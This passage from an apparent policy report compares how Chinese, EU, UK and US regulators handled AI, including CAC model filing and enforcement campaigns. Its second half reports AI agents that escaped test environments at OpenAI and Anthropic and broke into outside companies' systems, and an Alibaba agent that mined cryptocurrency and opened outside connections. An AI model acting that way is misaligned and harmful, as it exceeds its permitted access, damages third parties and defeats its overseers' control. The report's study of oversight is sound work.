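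Local governments also use filing to promote their industries. Beijing gives companies one-to-one guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) presents the number of approved models as a city achievement. The provincial office that checks a model is therefore part of a system that benefits from approving it.

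### Campaigns, removals and fines

After a service launches, the CAC mostly enforces its rules through campaigns called Qinglang ("clear and bright"), which last several months and each target one kind of problem. Earlier campaigns dealt with celebrity fan groups and online rumours. A campaign on AI began in April 2026, and services that had not filed were among its first targets. By early July the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, 26,000 accounts and 6 million pieces of content, according to the CAC's notice on the first phase. They also took down nine open-source datasets. The first phase of the 2025 campaign had dealt with about 3,500 products.

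Phase two focused on content people made with AI, such as fake disaster footage and impersonations of celebrities. By September, according to the CAC's notice on the phase, the authorities had removed another 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps.

Private companies do much of this work. Huawei's app store checks AI apps for a filing number and for labels on their output, so a service that hasn't filed may lose its customers before an official looks at it. Officials' penalties for small services are often mild. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing ordered an AI writing site that had produced banned content to stop generating text for 15 days.

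The largest penalty came in a personal data case. In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company DiDi listed in New York, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of it, and soon afterwards ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later it fined DiDi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), more than any previous GDPR fine, and fined two executives 1 million yuan each. The company had collected 107 million records of passengers' faces and nearly 12 million screenshots from users' phones. DiDi accepted the decision, left the New York exchange and could not sign up new users again until January 2023. In September 2023 the CAC fined the academic database CNKI 50 million yuan for similar breaches.

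AI developers have had much lighter treatment. In May 2025 a cybersecurity centre linked to the police published a list of 35 apps that had broken data rules. It included the chatbots of two leading developers, Zhipu and Moonshot. Zhipu's had collected more data than its users had agreed to, and Moonshot's Kimi had collected data unrelated to its functions. Neither company is known to have paid a fine.

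### How reliable the official figures are

The number of approved services is fairly reliable. The CAC publishes each service's name and number, providers must display them to users, and the yearly figures add up. But it doesn't publish refusals, so outsiders can't tell how often it refuses a model or what companies had to change.

The campaign totals are much weaker evidence. The notices do not define "dealing with" a product, which could mean anything from a warning to permanent closure. The second notice also hides the middle characters of the names of the accounts and apps it criticises, so journalists cannot easily check what happened to them. Officials have a reason to report large numbers, because they use the totals to show that a campaign worked. The fourfold rise since 2025 in products dealt with could reflect more violations, more enforcement effort or a wider definition.

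The first notice gives the full names of four important developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax, but only to praise their safeguards.

### Does filing deal with frontier risks?

Almost none of the 31 risks concern a model's capabilities. A provider has to show that its chatbot gives acceptable answers, but it does not have to measure whether the model could help a skilled person make a pathogen or break into a network, or whether it could evade its developer's control. In its 2024 requirements, the committee told providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people or replicate themselves, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological weapons, but it set no tests for these dangers.

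The pass mark would also be too lenient for such risks. A chatbot that mishandles one political question in twenty embarrasses the CAC, but a model that answered one in twenty serious questions about making a weapon would be far more dangerous, because the user could keep asking.

Filing requirements largely don't cover two kinds of frontier risk. A company can use a powerful model internally without filing it, and a developer that publishes a model's weights abroad does not seem to need a filing number, since it is not running a public service in China. The second gap is large because many leading Chinese models are open-weight.

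The CAC has dealt with frontier risks mainly through guidance. TC260 and a national cybersecurity centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and have updated it every year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the second version is not binding but may indicate which standards will follow. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the second version sets out more than 30 measures, such as being able to restore an earlier version of a model. A third version came out in September 2026, the same month China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and AI's use in biology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. For AI agents, a standards body has mapped 11 threats and proposed eight standards.

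People in official circles have not always considered these dangers pressing. Around the end of 2025, a large state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term. It also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to *AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that runs its own tests of leading models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

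Some developers have taken precautions of their own. Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and Moonshot restricted Kimi's use for hacking. MiniMax blocks users who try to write viruses or phishing software, according to the CAC. No filing rule is known to have required these steps.

The CAC can already examine a model before launch and keep it off the market, and it could add questions about weapons or hacking by revising a standard, without a new law. This is a good argument for the system, but capability tests also need biologists and security researchers, and the CAC's experience is in judging content.

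### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technology exports that China bans or restricts (Ministry of Commerce, 2026). The catalogue dates from 2001, and China has used it for political purposes before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave it a say in any sale.

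The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require a licence to export technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities, according to Xie and Huang (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. The state-owned Global Times reports that the ban would also cover core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

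Foreign customers could still use a Chinese model through an app or a programming interface, because the technology would stay in China. Running a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Open-source releases would also get automatic licences, and technology that is already public is exempt.

The licensing rules are still a draft, but a duty to register came into force immediately. Until the final catalogue takes effect, a company must tell the Ministry of Commerce who will receive a listed technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their open releases and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

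The ministry said one aim was to keep AI under human control, and the draft is more specific about hacking than any of the CAC's binding rules. It would give the state a record of some open-weight releases that filing misses. But registration wouldn't require safety test results, and a company could go on using a banned technology inside China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the proposals mainly as part of China's competition with Washington. The proposals, like the American controls on Anthropic's models in June, would not make the technology itself safer.

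### Quick and capable, or selective?

Al-Maamari argues that China's central directives allow fast, large-scale implementation but reduce transparency and outside scrutiny. China did move quickly, and had binding rules for chatbots two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. It can enforce these rules through a few app stores and platforms that have strong reasons to cooperate.

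*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes China's system as one that appears centrally controlled but in practice relies on provinces competing for growth. The University of Turku's analysis adds that involving several agencies in everyday oversight can cause friction and raise companies' costs.

There is also good evidence that enforcement serves industrial goals. The final versions of the 2023 rules and the rules on AI companions were easier to comply with than the drafts. In February 2026 the market regulator publicised cases against companies that had set up fake DeepSeek websites, which protected a national champion as well as its users. The timing of the action against DiDi suggests that the authorities cared at least as much about its New York listing as about passengers' privacy.

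Serving industry does not by itself make oversight weak, and the EU also delayed its high-risk rules partly to spare companies. A case in which the CAC kept a leading model off the market because of a dangerous capability, at a real cost to its developer, would settle the matter. No such case is public. One could have happened, since the CAC does not publish refusals, but its published tests would probably not have detected the danger.

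### The four tests applied

| Action | Information obtained | Speed | Fate of binding measures | Change by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing of AI services | Test results, training data checks and blocked keywords, before launch | About two months on average in Beijing | No known court challenge | Filtered data and answers |
| 2026 AI campaign | Not public | Three months for the first phase | No known court challenge | Products removed; new checks by app stores |
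| DiDi | Detailed records of data collection | App removed within days; fine after a year | Company accepted the fine | Data practices changed; left the New York exchange |
| Export registration | Recipient, country, purpose and price | Two developers registered within a week | Final catalogue pending | None known |

The appeals test is of little use here. On the other tests, filing does better than anything in the EU, the UK or the US, because every public chatbot goes through it and the provider has to hand over evidence first. Filing visibly affects the models. Chinese chatbots routinely refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which American chatbots readily describe.

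This supports the transfer hypothesis in one respect, because an old and powerful regulator got frontier developers to change their models before release. It supports the misfit hypothesis just as strongly, because the CAC got the changes its experience had taught it to look for, which concern what a model says in public.

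## How four jurisdictions responded to the same AI incidents

The four jurisdictions have mostly dealt with different companies and problems, which makes their records hard to compare. An incident that affects several of them at once makes comparison easier because the event, the company and most of the evidence are the same. If one authority opens an investigation within two weeks and another does nothing for months, the incident itself cannot explain the difference.

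The explanation could still be the law, the regulator's ability or its government's wishes. Comparing two incidents helps separate these, because some authorities dealt with both and their staff and political leaders barely changed in between. In one, AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, which no older law had anticipated. In the other, sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok spread, a harm that several older laws already covered.

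### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some unreleased models could attack computer systems. An agent running on two of the models left the company's closed environment without being told to, and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has recorded similar events in its own tests. More cases emerged later in the summer, including one in which OpenAI's models targeted a German website, according to MLex (2026).

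OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission before they told the public, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, so developers have one less reason not to report.

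It is uncertain whether the duty to report applied. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it did. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face incident, but that developers may not have to report future ones. Both companies had other reasons to report. They had signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for such reports, and the Commission was about to gain the power to fine them.

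| Date (2026) | Authority | Source of information | Power | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | European Commission | Both companies, before they went public | AI Act reporting duty, if it applied | Talks with both |
| August | California attorney general | Not public | State investigative powers | Formal investigation, then a subpoena in September |
| 24 August | European Commission | Not applicable | AI Act, Article 91 | Questions to more than 30 developers, perhaps not including these two |
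| By 9 September | State of California | Not public | Senate Bill 53 | Found the OpenAI incident below the reporting threshold |
| By 9 October | European Commission | Documents that both companies volunteered | AI Act, Article 91 | Formal requests to both |
| 14 October | Federal Trade Commission | Not public | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Demands for documents from both |
| 19 October | UK government | Not public | None over developers | Proposed new powers over AI security incidents |
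| 16 November | California attorney general | Its own investigation | Public nuisance and deception law | Lawsuit against OpenAI |

The Commission heard first and had the only law in force that clearly covered this kind of harm. California's Senate Bill 53 was the only American statute in force for frontier models, but the state said the Hugging Face incident did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, now says Governor Newsom should have signed the stricter bill he vetoed in 2024.

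EU and Californian law have opposite gaps. The EU requires reports of serious cyberattacks even if nobody is hurt, but its law may not cover a model that is still in testing. California's law covers models that a developer uses only internally, but not a break-in that injures nobody. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The request may be sincere, but stricter rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors.

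The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no mandate for AI safety. It started its inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and confirmed it at the end of September. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover marketing and privacy policies as well as security incidents and safeguards. Security incidents and safeguards are much closer to frontier risk than the false statements about people that led to the FTC's 2023 inquiry into ChatGPT.

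On 26 October, the day Anthropic was presenting its planned share sale to investors, the FTC also demanded testimony from the company's executives. Anthropic had told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC said that people at other AI companies had received the same demand but did not name them. This might be ordinary procedure, but the administration had already clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models, so politics may also have influenced the order in which the FTC proceeded.

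The UK had the weakest legal powers, because AISI could only ask the companies for information and the government's proposed powers over AI security incidents had not become law. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its own investigation of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, when the Commission had only just sent its first questions to developers.

By July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with a duty to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). But there is no documented Chinese incident on the same scale. The nearest involved a coding agent that Alibaba researchers described around the start of 2026. During training, and without being told to, the agent used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside machine. The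 researchers learned of this from the company's security alerts. The agent did not attack anybody else, and there is no public sign that a regulator responded, so China's response cannot be compared with the others.

### Does the AI Act cover a model still in testing?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Legislators probably had in mind a company testing privately, and the Act does not address a private test that reaches someone else's systems.

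According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it would be a stretch to say a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped. This exemption has an exception for real-world testing, but the exception does not obviously help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in is hard to describe that way.

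The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The incident affected some of Hugging Face's EU customers. The Commission also told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case.

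The text gives this reading some support. Under one recital, the duties on developers should not apply to a model they use only for internal processes, as long as that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A break-in at a company that stores other people's data could well affect their rights. But recitals are not binding, and this one is about internal use in general, not tests.

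The virus analogy suggests that the Act starts to apply only when a model escapes. The duty to assess and reduce the risk of escape would then start too late to fulfil. A developer could be punished for later failures, such as not reporting the escape, but it would be odd to punish it for a weak test environment that the law did not cover at the time.

According to Stanciuc's summary, people familiar with the inquiry gave Bloomberg a different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This seems the better basis for a case, because the code of practice that both companies signed calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including its development. The argument's weakness is that a code cannot extend the reach of the statute it interprets.

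The exemption ends when a model reaches the market, so it may also protect the two companies to different degrees. OpenAI said its models were unreleased, but if any of the Claude models was already on sale in the EU, Anthropic could not rely on the exemption.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, wants the Commission to publish its interpretation, because deciding case by case does not give companies legal certainty. If the exemption proves broad, he thinks the EU should amend the Act. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that nobody can read the exemption as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that operates in the real world. His argument is a good reason for legislators to close the gap, but a court would have to decide whether the Act already does so.

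Scannell also told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models on the European market, but Article 93 lets the Commission do so. It is unclear whether that power covers unreleased models.

In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It had called a special meeting of its outside experts on 9 October to discuss loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. According to Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, the experts said leading companies' security had not kept up with their models and worried that many incidents might go unreported. If the Commission opens formal proceedings, the first dispute will probably be about the exemption, and either company could take it to the EU's courts.

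### Sexualised images made with Grok

At the end of December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Grok often did so, and some of the images showed minors. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* attributes this to a loophole left by new image-editing tools. Grok posted many of the images publicly, so victims, journalists and regulators could see them.

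Authorities in the EU, the UK and the US had opened five formal investigations by 17 February, none of them under a law written for frontier models.

| Date (2026) | Authority | Law | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Online Safety Act 2023 | Formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | California attorney general | State laws on intimate images and unfair business practices | Investigation of xAI, then a letter on 16 January telling it to stop |
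| 26 January | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Formal proceedings against X |
| 3 February | Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Data protection law | Formal investigations of X and xAI |
| 17 February | Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR | Inquiry into X |

Ofcom responded fastest. It contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened an investigation on 12 January. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to block a service in the UK. But the Act mainly covers content that people share with each other. In February Ofcom said it could not investigate images that people made in the separate Grok app, because the Act does not cover every kind of chatbot.

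Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission asked whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them to the platform in the EU. The AI Act requires something fairly similar of model developers. A smaller service with the same image tool would not have had the same duty under the Digital Services Act.

Data protection authorities started later, although an edited photograph of a real person is clearly personal data. They also asked the most about design. The British regulator asked whether X and xAI had built in safeguards against such images, and the Irish inquiry covers whether X assessed the risks beforehand.

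In the US, California's attorney general acted within days of the British regulator. Federal law was less useful. The Take It Down Act had made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent in May 2025, but platforms did not have to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint until May 2026. The FTC therefore could not yet enforce that duty in January 2026.

X restricted Grok's image tools to paying subscribers on 9 January, a step the British prime minister's office called insulting to victims. On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. No authority in the EU, the UK or the US had ordered this. The investigations probably helped, but so did public anger, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok a few days earlier. When Reuters reporters tested Grok later in January, it still produced sexualised images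 of people in many cases, even after they told it the person had not agreed.

X and Grok are not officially available in China, so Chinese regulators had no reason to respond, but they had dealt with the same kind of harm at home. The targets of the first phase of the 2025 campaign against AI misuse included apps that undress people in photographs. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of the AI companion app Alien Chat to four years and 18 months in prison, respectively, for producing obscene material for profit, and they appealed. That case concerned sexual text, not pictures of real people, but it suggests that China will use criminal law against the makers of a small AI product as well as its users.

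### The two cases compared

| Test | Agent incidents | Grok images, to mid-February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information obtained | Early notice and formal replies in the EU; California alleges stonewalling | X's explanation to Ofcom by its deadline; the rest not public |
| Speed | No formal EU proceedings after four months; California sued in under four months | Five formal investigations in about seven weeks |
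| Fate of binding measures | None imposed | None imposed |
| Change by the company | None that anyone can trace to a regulator | Limits on image editing within about two weeks, only partly effective |

The European Commission is the most useful comparison because it handled both sets of incidents. It opened formal proceedings over Grok in less than four weeks. It had known about the agent incidents since July but had still not opened any proceedings over them in early December. The Commission was equally willing to confront American companies in both cases, but it acted far more quickly under the Digital Services Act than under the AI Act.

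Experience is one explanation. The team that enforces the Digital Services Act was larger than the AI Office's safety unit and had fined X a month earlier, so it already had a file on the company and lawyers who knew it. This fits only a narrow form of the transfer hypothesis, because the experience was with one law and one company. It did not help the safety unit work out how the AI Act applied to an escaped agent.

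The type of harm is another explanation, because even an experienced regulator would probably have responded more slowly to the agent incidents than to the images. Anyone with an account could see the images, and the victims could complain. The public learned of the agent incidents only because the companies disclosed them, and a regulator needs technical staff to understand how a test failed. Sexualised images of people who have not consented are also clearly unlawful in much of Europe, while the Commission still has to establish that the AI Act covers a model in testing.

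The response of California's attorney general slightly strengthens the case for the transfer hypothesis. The office used old powers in both cases, and it is the only authority to have sued a developer over the agent incidents. Its powers are broad enough to use against a chatbot's images and, later the same year, a rogue agent. The drawback is that they leave open whether the law covers an AI agent, which a statute written for the purpose would have settled in advance.

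The evidence for the misfit hypothesis is mixed. As it predicts, older regulators responded better to the harm they were built for, and no data protection or competition authority in the EU or the UK has announced a case over the agents. Under the hypothesis, older regimes should also push governments towards the wrong tools, but the FTC and California stretched theirs to ask about containment and safeguards. The older regulators seem to have been mostly absent from the agent case, and there is little evidence that they got in the way.

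Legislators may also pay more attention to problems that older regimes already cover. Within weeks of the Grok images, the British government brought into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent and promised to put all chatbots under the Online Safety Act. The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act included a ban on AI that generates such images. In both cases an existing law had an obvious gap, and legislators knew which body would enforce the change. It is less clear which body is responsible for the gap that the agents exposed. The Commission prefers to interpret the AI Act's exemption, and the UK has so far proposed a clause whose details will come later.

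Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would help to distinguish between these explanations. If the Commission moves quickly once a court or a new law has settled whether the Act covers testing, the wording of the exemption was the main obstacle. If it still moves slowly, the shortage of experience and staff will look like the better explanation.
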